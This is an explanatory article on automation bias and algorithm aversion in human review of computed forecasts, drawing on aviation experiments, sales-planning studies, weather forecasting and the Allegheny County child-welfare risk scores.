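# Automation bias in the review of AI-generated forecasts and scenarios

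## What automation bias is and when a review improves a forecast

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it against other evidence. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying people who flew simulated aircraft with computerised warning systems. Researchers have since looked for it in medicine, hiring, military planning and everyday work with chatbots.

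Software now produces the first version of many forecasts. Retailers' systems project next month's sales, weather models compute tomorrow's temperatures, and statistical tools score the risk that a child will come to harm. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, estimate the odds of world events. They also write *scenario sets*, which are descriptions of several possible futures, meant to cover what matters without predicting which will occur. Organisations that use such output usually promise that a person will check it before anyone acts on it. That person may let a wrong forecast through or wrongly change a right one, and a fair judgment of the check has to count both errors.

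### From cockpits to chatbots

The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues define automation bias as the use of "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", as quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on her work with Mosier, separates two mistakes that the bias produces. An *error of omission* is a failure to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it. An *error of commission* is a wrong action that someone takes because the machine advised it.

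The first experiment in Skitka's report shows both errors. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended what to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times.

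Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on their screen, and 23% of them followed all six.

In the same experiment, the aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group, because the aid was right so often. Participants in that group underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. They went along with its mistakes even though they believed it made some. The participants were students using a joystick, and they had a second instrument that was always right, which no reviewer of forecasts has.

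In three further studies, Skitka examined why people make commission errors. People might never look at the other evidence, or they might look at it and give it less weight than the machine's advice. Placing the evidence next to the forecast during a review helps with the first problem but does little for the second.

Researchers have also studied the related problem of *complacency*, the reduced monitoring of a machine that is usually right. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias also affects experts, and it occurs in teams as well as individuals.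 Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

Researchers define automation bias and its related errors differently. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tie wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, whereas Parasuraman and Manzey count both omissions and commissions as automation bias. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an omission as a failure to act on an accurate signal. That is nearly the opposite of Skitka's definition, which is the one that fits forecasts. Anyone comparing error counts across studies has to check which definitions each study uses.

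The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, defines automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. It concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools. Its examples range from medical diagnosis to an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort. According to the report, independent researchers have little access to records of real use. The size of the effect also varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, which makes a figure from one setting weak evidence about another.

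### One forecast, several mistakes

Suppose an analyst at a grain importer gets a weekly forecast from a language model. This week's forecast gives a 10% chance that a certain port will close for more than seven days before the end of the year. Her inbox contains a notice that the dockworkers' union has voted to strike.

If she routes the cargo through the port relying on the 10%, without opening the notice or after dismissing it, she commits an error of commission. If the software also sends an alert whenever a port looks risky, and she takes no precaution this week because no alert arrived, she commits an error of omission.

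Complacency describes her habits over the preceding months. After forty sound forecasts, she had stopped opening union notices. The term refers to how much she checks, while omission and commission refer to what she then does or fails to do. Complacency can go unnoticed for a long time because her neglect does no harm in weeks when the forecast is sound.

*Anchoring* is the pull of a first number on a later estimate, and it can occur even when someone considers the evidence. Suppose the analyst reads the notice, thinks it over and raises the model's 10% to 25%, but would have said 50% if she had never seen the model's figure. A colleague's figure could have had the same effect, which is a reason to distinguish anchoring from automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, treats the two as separate effects. It adopts a method from an earlier review by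 Goddard and colleagues that isolates automation bias by counting the cases in which someone first judged correctly alone and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. This method requires a record of the first judgment, so it can't be used if the analyst sees the 10% before writing down her own estimate.

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject or discount a machine's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Suppose the strike notice turns out to be two years old, and the model's estimates have been more accurate than the analyst's all year. She still replaces the model's 10% with 40% because she does not believe software can understand ports.

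*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI teams, places algorithm aversion and automation bias at opposite ends of a spectrum, but the same group of people can seem to show both. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. Most of the datasets concerned medical images, online reviews and misinformation, and one concerned the likelihood of rearrest. When the AI contradicted people and was right, they adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 80% of cases and followed the wrong advice in the other 20%. Their reluctance to accept correct advice may not be aversion to algorithms in particular, since people may hold on to a first opinion whoever contradicts it.

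A *missing scenario* is a possibility that a scenario set should contain but does not. For example, the model's list of threats to the port might cover strikes, storms and floods but leave out an attack on the customs computers. This is a fault in the output, whereas an error of omission is a fault in what the reviewer does.

### Why forecasts are hard to check

When a forecast comes out, a reviewer cannot check it against the outcome, as they could check an invoice against a delivery note, because the outcome has not happened yet.

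Waiting for the outcome gives only limited evidence of whether the forecast was good. If the port closes, the 10% forecast may still have been a good one, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. The closure would be some evidence that 10% was too low, because it is three times as likely if the real chance was 30%. But an analyst who had solid grounds for 10% should not abandon them over one closure.

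Forecasters therefore score probabilities in batches. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. The port forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the port closes and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it stays open. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecast is p, the expected score works out as

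q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Here q(1 − q) is the contribution of chance, which no forecaster can remove, and (p − q)² is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. If the true chance q is 30% and the forecast p is 10%, chance contributes 0.21 and the mistake only 0.04, so the mistake can't be distinguished from luck in any single score.

Forecasts are *calibrated* when events that they put at 10% happen about one time in ten. If twenty independent forecasts of 10% are calibrated, two of the events should happen on average, and five or more would happen in only about 4% of such batches. Five events would therefore be a fair reason for suspicion. But if the true chance of each event was 30%, four or fewer would still happen in about 24% of batches, so this test would miss a threefold error almost one time in four, even with twenty known outcomes. A reviewer who must approve a forecast before the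 outcome is known has no results to test.

Not every fault in a forecast is that elusive. The port example shows how much the kinds differ.

| Kind of error | In the port forecast | What the reviewer can hold it against |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong inputs or arithmetic | Last year's shipping schedule; a sum that does not add up | The data source; a recalculation |
| False facts | A strike in 2024 that never took place | News archives and official records |
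| Bad reasoning | A strike vote treated as proof that a strike will follow | The argument itself; how often past votes led to strikes |
| Miscalibrated probability | 10% where the evidence supports 30% | Many earlier forecasts with known outcomes |
| Missing scenario | No attack on the customs computers | Nothing on the page; only outside knowledge or a separately written list |

A conscientious reviewer with half an hour will probably spend it checking sums and dates, because she can tell when she has finished checking them. She may correct every error in them and still leave a wrong probability unchanged. Any claim that reviewers "catch errors" therefore needs to specify which errors.

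Measuring automation bias requires knowing what errors the AI's output contained. Experimenters therefore add *planted errors* to the output and check whether reviewers catch them. A false date is easy to plant, but planting a miscalibrated probability requires knowing the right probability, which experimenters rarely do outside artificial problems. There is therefore likely to be most evidence about the faults that are easiest to check.

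### When a yes-or-no review helps

Take the simplest kind of review. The reviewer sees each forecast and either passes it or makes an *override*, a decision to change or reject the machine's output. Three numbers describe the situation:

- e, the error share: the fraction of the machine's outputs that are wrong;
- h, the *catch rate*: the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer marks as wrong;
- f, the *false alarm rate*: the share of correct outputs that the reviewer marks as wrong.

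Assume for now that every caught error ends up repaired and that every false alarm spoils a correct item. Out of all items, the reviewer then repairs a fraction e·h and spoils a fraction (1 − e)·f. The error share after review is e − e·h + (1 − e)·f, so the review reduces errors only if

e·h > (1 − e)·f

or, rearranged, if e is greater than f/(f + h).

A reviewer who catches 70% of wrong forecasts and wrongly objects to 5% of correct ones can lower or raise the share of errors, depending on how often the machine is wrong. If the machine is wrong 20% of the time, then in 1,000 forecasts she repairs 140 and spoils 40, and the error share falls from 20% to 10%. If it is wrong only 5% of the time, she repairs 35 and spoils 47.5 on average, and the error share rises from 5% to 6.25%, because there are fewer wrong forecasts to fix and more correct ones to spoil. Her review reduces errors only when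 the machine is wrong more than about 6.7% of the time.

A catch rate alone therefore proves little. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes in a mathematical appendix that, without a limit or a penalty on false alarms, a checker could detect every error by rejecting everything.

The averages from Berger and colleagues allow a rough test of the inequality on real decisions. Their AI was right 77% of the time, so e is 0.23. In 13% of all cases, the AI was wrong and contradicted a person who was right. People kept their answer in 80% of those cases, avoiding errors in about 10.4% of all cases. In 21% of all cases, the AI was right and contradicted a person who was wrong. People rejected the advice in 66% of those cases, introducing errors in about 13.9% of all cases. On these averages, letting people overrule the AI lowered accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points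 compared with accepting its answers. The averages hide differences between the datasets, and in some of them people with AI advice did better than the AI alone.

The assumption about repairs is generous. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) worked through a case in which repairs often fail, in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, a much older paper that went online that year. Their decision aid is right 70% of the time, and its user, working alone, is right 60% of the time. The user rejects half of the advice without being able to tell good from bad, and by then she has so little time left that her own answer is right only 40% of the time. Together they are right 55% of the time, which is worse than either alone. If the user can partly tell good advice from bad, accepting 70% of the good and 30% of the bad, the combined accuracy rises to 66%. That is better than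 she does alone but worse than the 70% she would get by accepting everything.

That second user has e = 0.3, h = 0.7 and f = 0.3, and the simple inequality puts her exactly at break-even, with 0.21 on each side. The missing four points come from her own mistakes after she rejects the advice. If r is the chance that the reviewer's replacement is right, the condition becomes

e·h·r > (1 − e)·f·(1 − r)

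and with r = 0.4 she repairs 0.084 and spoils 0.126. For the grain analyst, noticing that 10% is wrong is the easier half of the job. She still has to find a better number.

Failed corrections also reduce the benefit of review in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), which simulates error checks in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. Software flags suspect payments and staff try to correct them. When the chance that staff fix a flagged error drops from 100% to 60%, the number of jurisdictions that reach the error target falls from 21 to 17, or from 27 to 24 if ordinary review continues alongside the software. Failed corrections still take up staff time. The researchers assumed these success rates, so the simulation estimates how much failed corrections matter but not how often they occur.

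The inequality also gives a repaired error and a spoiled forecast equal weight. If an unforeseen port closure costs the importer ten times as much as a needless detour, errors that would hide a closure should count ten times as much, and a review that increases the total number of errors may still be worthwhile. Review also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) sets up a task in which each look-up takes 3 minutes and each escaped error loses 10 hours. Checking every line takes 27 minutes, which saves time on average once the error rate passes 27/600, or 4.5%. The reviewer in that test was an AI model, and people may behave differently. The model nearly always checked either nothing or everything, and it switched near the break-even point.

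The three numbers change when the model improves, which is a problem for organisations that set up a review once and leave it alone. A better model lowers e, but it may also lower h, because the remaining errors are hard to see. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm and its security configuration* (2026) reports this pattern in face matching. Stricter settings left fewer false matches, and human reviewers became progressively worse at catching those that were left, though review still reduced false matches under a range of settings. Reviewers may also pay less attention when errors are rare. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation bias errors with constantly accurate systems than with variable ones.

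Suppose a new model cuts the error share from 20% to 5%, and the reviewer's catch rate falls from 70% to 40%. If her false alarm rate stays at 5%, the review now repairs 0.02 and spoils 0.0475. If she has become more trusting in general and her false alarm rate has also fallen to 1%, the review spoils only 0.0095 and still helps a little. Her false alarm rate has to be measured to find out which of these happens.

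### What an override rate can show

Most organisations do not know h or f, but they do know the override rate, which is how often reviewers change something. A *ceremonial review*, or rubber stamp, is one whose result does not depend on whether the output is right or wrong, which means that h equals f. The override rate is e·h + (1 − e)·f, and very different reviews can have the same rate, so critics cannot tell from a low rate alone that a review is ceremonial.

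The override rate alone does not show whether a review improved the forecasts. Suppose two departments each review 1,000 forecasts and override 25, a rate of 2.5%. In the first, the machine made 20 errors. The reviewers corrected 18 of them but made 7 correct forecasts wrong, so 9 wrong forecasts remain. In the second, the machine made 200 errors. The reviewers picked forecasts to change more or less at random, corrected 5 errors and made 20 correct forecasts wrong, so 215 wrong forecasts remain.

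A high override rate also does not show whether reviewers are catching errors. A manager who slightly adjusts every third forecast to show she was involved has an override rate of 33%, but she checks the forecasts no more carefully than a reviewer who approves everything. Telling real review from token review requires measuring how often reviewers object to wrong output and how often they object to correct output, either by planting errors or by waiting until enough outcomes are known.

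## Sales planners and weather forecasters who correct computed forecasts

Sales planners and weather forecasters routinely change computed forecasts, and they learn what happened within days or months. When an organisation keeps the original forecast, the revised one and the outcome, researchers can check whether each change helped, and few other kinds of review leave such good records.

### How planners change sales forecasts

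Large manufacturers and retailers use software to forecast each product's sales, usually by projecting past sales forward. These projections do not account for upcoming changes such as a half-price offer next month, so planners review the forecasts for the more important products and change the ones they think are wrong. They often do this in a meeting with colleagues from marketing, sales and production.

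Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, the planners' changes made the forecasts more accurate on average. Larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often reduced it. Planners were much more likely to improve a forecast by lowering it than by raising it.

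*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same research, covers 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products from four companies. Three of the companies made medicines, food and household goods, and the fourth was a retailer. The manufacturers forecast monthly, and their planners changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts. The retailer forecast weekly, and its planners changed 14% of forecasts in one product group and 8% in the other.

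The table gives errors as percentages of actual sales, so a forecast of 120 units has an error of 20% if the company sells 100. A change went in the wrong direction if, for example, the planner raised the forecast and sales were lower than the software's original figure.

| Planners' changes | Number | Mean error, before and after | Median error, before and after | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
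| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1%, then 39.6% | 20.2%, then 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9%, then 26.6% | 20.7%, then 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1%, then 64.9% | 21.2%, then 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9%, then 28.5% | 25.0%, then 20.9% | 20.5% |

The manufacturers' upward changes lowered the median error but raised the mean, because a few of them produced very large errors. The retailer's upward changes did badly on both measures, and half of them moved the forecast in the wrong direction.

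Part of the gap between upward and downward changes comes from using percentage errors, which penalize high forecasts more than low ones. A forecast of 200 units has an error of 100% if the company sells 100, but a forecast of 100 has an error of only 50% if the company sells 200. The last column does not have this problem, but planners did worse there too when they raised a forecast.

The retailer's software was also a weak standard of comparison. For the products whose forecasts the planners lowered, the mean error was 40.9% for the software and 28.5% for the planners, but repeating the previous week's sales would have reduced it to 24.5%. Planners could not have followed this rule exactly, because they had only provisional figures for the latest week. An organisation that compares its planners only with its own software may conclude that they add a lot of value when it needs better software.

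Larger upward changes went in the right direction more often than smaller ones. The shares were 74% and 55% at the manufacturers, and 61% and 36% at the retailer. Fildes and colleagues suggest that planners make big changes when they have reliable news and hedge with small ones when they don't.

A ban on small changes failed when the researchers tested it on data they had set aside. Small upward mistakes had added little to the error, and the ban also removed small downward changes that had helped. Halving every upward change cut the mean error from 42.5% to 38.1% at the manufacturers and from 47.7% to 38.5% at the retailer. But halving the downward changes raised the mean error, because planners had often lowered those forecasts too little.

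### Forecasts that are really stocking decisions

Planners raise forecasts too often and too far, possibly out of optimism or fear of running out of stock. At the retailer, Fildes and colleagues found that planners often confused the forecast of demand with the decision about how much to stock, which the researchers think accounts for much of the bias.

Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, tested for this kind of confusion in 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. Companies set a *service level*, a target for how reliably a product should be in stock. The target should affect how much the company orders but not how much it expects to sell. Participants tended to overestimate sales during promotions when the target was high. The researchers had expected people to be more careful with products that spoil quickly but found no convincing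 evidence of this. In earlier experiments they cite, the target influenced forecasters even when they were clearly told to give the most likely figure and had a financial reason to be accurate.

A forecast that is too high can still be good for business. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes a field study by Fahse and colleagues of AI-assisted sales forecasts in a bakery business. The AI support made forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell. A planner who adds twenty loaves to a forecast may be sensibly guarding against empty shelves. But because she has recorded the higher number as a prediction, the next person to use it may add a safety margin of their own. Recording the forecast and the order quantity separately would at least let someone score each one.

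More recent evidence is slightly less favourable to planners than the 2009 article. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' changes typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of products. Results varied a lot between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues quote a range of 16.5% to 84.4% for improvements in accuracy, apparently meaning the share of products that improved. Downward changes again did better than upward ones, especially when they were large.

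In the same reanalysis, Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information that the software lacked. This undermines the usual case for having planners, which is that they have such information. Planners seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal ran two experiments on how forecasters handle news about promotions when much of it has no known predictive value. Fahimnia and colleagues summarise the finding as a warning that such news can harm accuracy.

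Some researchers now want software to make the adjustments too. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a language-model agent that revises the first forecast through a restricted set of actions and supports each one with evidence. This would leave a record of the reasons for every change, which planners rarely keep, but someone would have to review the agent's changes.

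### A retail experiment with three degrees of human involvement

Planners choose which forecasts to change, so the changed forecasts in company records already differed from the others before the planners changed them. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning products to different forecasting procedures. They worked with a multinational supplier of consumer goods and one of China's largest online retailers. The experiment covered 1,888 products and 15 forecasters, each with more than four years of experience in online retail.

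The supplier's forecasting process had six steps, from converting the retailer's product codes to releasing the final forecast. Under *automation*, which covered 873 products, the machine-learning system handled all six steps alone. Under *adjustable automation*, which covered 746, forecasters could intervene in two steps, by reviewing how the system divided demand among customers and regions and by adjusting the balance between the supplier's own forecast and the retailer's. Under *augmentation*, which covered 269, forecasters worked with the system at every step.

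The researchers then looked at forecasts for 2 weeks and 13 weeks ahead. They treated products launched less than six months earlier as highly uncertain, since these have little sales history, and older products as less uncertain. The table gives the average forecast errors after adjusting for price, turnover and other differences between products. The error measure differs between the two horizons, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

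| Procedure | New products, 2 weeks | New products, 13 weeks | Established products, 2 weeks | Established products, 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 0.81 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 1.59 |
| Adjustable automation | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 1.35 |
| Augmentation | 1.99 | 2.23 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

With new products, involving people at every step more than doubled the error of both the 2-week and 13-week forecasts, while involving them at two steps made no statistically clear difference. With established products, involving people at every step halved the error of the 13-week forecasts but brought no clear gain over leaving the system alone for the 2-week forecasts. Involving them at two steps worked best for the 2-week forecasts, cutting the error by nearly 40%.

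Revilla and colleagues explain this by how well people can interpret sales histories of different lengths. With a long history, an experienced forecaster can spot something unusual and look at the underlying level of sales instead of the latest jump, but with a short one she is likely to mistake random ups and downs for a trend. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment varied only how much people were involved and didn't test what they were thinking.

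The result for new products also rests on few cases. About 27% of all the products were new, so the augmentation group contained only about 73 new products if they were spread evenly across the groups. The analysis covers forecasts from a single week, the last of a 50-week period that ended in April 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted shopping in China. I would be surprised if the exact figures held elsewhere. It is harder to attribute to one unusual week the broader finding that the same forecasters can halve the error on one kind of product and double it on another.

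### Why people change good forecasts

Company records cannot show why a planner overrides a forecast. The planner may have relevant new information, poor software, or a boss who wants to avoid empty shelves, and none of these reasons is algorithm aversion. Laboratory experiments can exclude such reasons.

Fildes and colleagues cite experiments in which participants adjusted statistical forecasts without extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in random variation. In an Australian experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995), participants kept adjusting even when a display showed them that their adjustments were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

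Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, studied how people respond after seeing a machine make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers and used application data, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how well real students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

Some participants first saw the model's prediction and the true result for each of 15 students. Others saw the results alongside their own predictions or both sets of predictions, or saw nothing. Everyone then chose whether their pay for the next ten students would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned them a dollar.

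Most participants who had not seen the model make forecasts were willing to rely on it. Those who had seen it were less likely to choose it, even if its forecasts had been more accurate than their own. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. This is awkward for a forecasting department, because even an excellent sales model makes visible errors every month.

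In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let people change the model's forecasts a little. In the paper's first study, 288 participants predicted school students' results in a maths test, knowing that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. A second could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. A fourth saw every forecast and could use it however they liked.

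People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify it, and they forecast better as a result. How much they could modify it hardly mattered, so they seem to have wanted some control but not necessarily much. In a supplementary study, people showed the same preference when the forecasts came from another participant, so the wish to adjust forecasts is not only a reaction to machines.

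The benefit of allowing adjustments comes from people who would otherwise have abandoned the model. Suppose the model misses by 17.5 percentiles, or 18.5 after people adjust it, and people alone miss by 25. If 30% of people accept a fixed model and 70% accept an adjustable one, the average error is 22.75 with the fixed model and 20.45 with the adjustable one. But if everyone has to start from the model, as planners in many companies do, adjustment just adds one percentile to the error. The experiment therefore supports small adjustments mainly where people are free to ignore the software.

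*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea with 280 people who forecast hourly bicycle rentals. Again, people were more willing to use the model when they could adjust it. Showing them graphs of how the model used temperature, time of day and other inputs had no statistically significant effect on their willingness to use it. Sixty-eight participants beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. Some of them may have spotted real weaknesses in the model, but with only 20 forecasts each, some would beat it by luck.

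Algorithm aversion only partly describes how planners behave at work. The planners whom Fildes and colleagues studied changed most of the manufacturers' forecasts, which looks like distrust. But they also tended to give the software's figure too much weight in the final number, and nearly half of their downward changes were in the right direction but too small, which looks more like anchoring. A planner can make unnecessary changes to some forecasts and still change too little when she has a good reason to adjust one.

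### Weather forecasters and their guidance

National weather services run computer models of the atmosphere several times a day, and forecasters call the output *guidance*. A further step, called *model output statistics*, compares past model output with the weather that followed at a particular place and corrects for the model's usual errors there. If the model's forecasts for a valley are regularly two degrees too warm, this step subtracts two degrees. A forecaster then decides whether to keep the result.

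In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), Leonard Snellman of the US National Weather Service warned of a "meteorological cancer", in which forecasters would stop practising meteorology and merely pass on what the computers produced. He was describing automation bias well before psychologists named it. He worried about skill as well as accuracy, since a forecaster who has passed on good guidance for years may be unable to recognise bad guidance.

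In *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts Compared to Operational, Consensus, and Weighted Model Output Statistics*, Baars and Mass (2005) compared a year of official forecasts at 29 American locations with statistically corrected computer forecasts. A combination of the corrected forecasts from several models was at least as accurate as the human forecasts at nearly all locations. Forecasters did best, relative to the computer forecasts, on the first day ahead and when temperatures were far from normal for the season.

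Novak and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, found a similar result in several years of national forecasts. For heavy rain on the first day, forecasters improved on two American models by 20% to 40% and on the leading European model by 5% to 15%. When they changed a guidance temperature by at least 8°F, they generally improved it a lot. But they did not beat the best guidance, which combined many model runs and corrected them for local conditions and known biases.

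Both weather forecasters and sales planners tend to make better large changes than small ones. The choice of comparison matters as much for weather as it did at the retailer. Forecasters look very useful compared with one raw model, but much less useful compared with a well-corrected average of several, because averaging removes some of the errors that forecasters used to remove by hand.

AI weather models have added to this competition. They learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the physical equations, and can produce a forecast with far less computing time. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one operationally in February 2025, alongside its physics-based model. The US weather agency NOAA introduced a set of AI models in December 2025, and reported that they forecast the tracks of tropical storms better but their intensity worse.

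A forecaster who trusts such a model because it gets the track right could therefore be misled about the wind. She has to learn where the new models fail, and her experience with the older ones only partly helps. She also has more forecasts to choose from. Baars and Mass, and Novak and colleagues, compared people with earlier guidance, so their results don't show whether forecasters improve on AI models, which are probably harder to beat.

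### Does fast feedback make corrections useful?

A common explanation for weather forecasters' good judgment is that they get fast, clear feedback. A forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and her forecast had no effect on the rain. A sales planner's feedback is less clear because her forecast can affect sales. If she forecasts 100 units, the shop orders 100 and customers want 150, the records will show sales of 100, and her forecast will look perfect even though it was 50 units too low.

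The companies that Fildes and colleagues visited made it even harder for planners to learn from their changes. The planners' screens did not clearly show past sales and errors, and planners could not reliably tell whether their changes had helped. Three of the four systems let planners note their reasons for a change, but they did this so haphazardly that they could not use the notes to explain their own past changes. None of the companies tried to find out why changes had gone in the wrong direction.

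Planners showed little sign of learning from their mistakes. At the manufacturers, 31.6% of all changes went the wrong way, compared with 33.0% of changes that followed a wrong-way change in the previous period. Some products are harder to forecast, which would raise the second figure, but planners who learned quickly from their mistakes should have lowered it.

The evidence so far supports the feedback explanation, since the planners had poor feedback and corrected poorly. Other evidence fits it less well. The retailer's planners saw outcomes every week and the manufacturers' planners only every month, yet the retailer's upward changes were much worse, though the confusion with stocking decisions could account for that. In the experiment by Revilla and colleagues, people helped most when forecasting established products 13 weeks ahead, where feedback takes longest to arrive. Lim and O'Connor's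 participants kept the habit despite very clear feedback.

Feedback can also mislead reviewers. Participants in the business-school experiment saw the true result after every forecast, and this led many of them to reject the model. They learned that it made mistakes, but not that their own would be worse. A reviewer needs to see the machine's forecast, her own version and the outcome together, over many cases.

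The number of changes needed to show that a reviewer improves forecasts depends on how often her changes help. If they help 60% of the time, she needs about 194 independent changes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing her record from a coin toss by the usual statistical standard. A weather forecaster who changes one temperature a day makes that many in a little over six months. A planner who changes one product's forecast each month needs 16 years, or much less if she pools her products. An analyst who estimates the chance of port closures may never make enough changes.

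Having newer information than the machine may matter more than feedback. This would explain why weather forecasters do best on the first day ahead, when they can see radar and satellite images that arrived after the model began its run. It would also explain why large changes work well in both professions, if people make them mostly when they have solid news. The 2025 reanalysis weakens this explanation because it found that planners made little effective use of information the software lacked. Perhaps they rarely had such information, or could not tell it from gossip. A company could investigate by asking planners to write down, before each change, any information they have that the software lacks, and then comparing the accuracy of changes with and without such information.

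## Child-welfare screeners who were shown faulty risk scores

Workers on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have received a software-generated risk score for most reports since August 2016. They also hear what the caller says, which is information the software lacks. A fault made many of the early scores wrong. Researchers could not ethically have planted false scores in real reports of child abuse, as experimenters do with errors elsewhere, so the fault gave them a rare *natural experiment*, a comparison created by events outside their control.

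In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used accidental errors in the risk scores to test whether screeners followed wrong scores as readily as correct ones. They concluded that screeners were less likely to follow the wrong ones. There is good evidence that screeners did not follow the scores blindly, but much weaker evidence that they recognised which ones were wrong.

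### What the score predicts and who decides

The hotline records about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). The law requires the county to investigate some of them, such as reports of bodily injury or sexual abuse. For most others, staff decide whether to send a social worker to the family's home. An unnecessary investigation can traumatize a family, but failing to investigate when necessary can leave a child in danger.

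The software, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, originally combined two statistical models. According to *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), the *placement model* estimates the chance that a child will enter foster care within two years if the county investigates. The *re-referral model* estimates the chance that someone will report the child again within two years if the county does not investigate. Both use county records on the family, including earlier child-welfare cases, criminal history, mental health care and welfare benefits.

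The software turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20. The worker sees one score, the highest that any child in the report received from either model. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the software also labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". Staff can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

One model predicts whether a child will be placed in foster care, and the other predicts whether the child will be reported again. Both outcomes are indirect measures of harm, because placement depends on what the authorities decide and a new report depends on whether somebody calls. A correctly calculated score can therefore still be a poor guide to whether a child needs help.

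### What went wrong with the scores

When the software looked up a family's history, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the model could score a father with four earlier reports against him as if he had none. Some scores also differed because the county's information about the adults in a case changed over time.

De-Arteaga and colleagues compared each report's *shown score*, which appeared on the worker's screen, with its *assessed score*, which the model produced later from the corrected inputs. Their data covered 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017, excluding those in which the worker had no choice.

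At the same displayed score, the share of reports that workers investigated differed considerably depending on whether the score was correct, so they were not simply following the number on the screen.

| Reports | Share that staff sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Shown score of 11 to 15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Shown score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | Around 30% |
| All reports with a mandatory label on screen | 66% |
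| Reports with a mandatory label by mistake | 57% |

Workers also investigated reports that should have had the label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. They were worse at discounting scores that were too high. Inflated scores made little difference to the share of reports they investigated, except in the highest range, where they investigated fewer of the reports with inflated scores.

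The screeners took some account of the tool. After it was introduced, the share of reports they investigated stayed at around 45% overall but rose from 58% to 71% among reports that qualified for the mandatory label.

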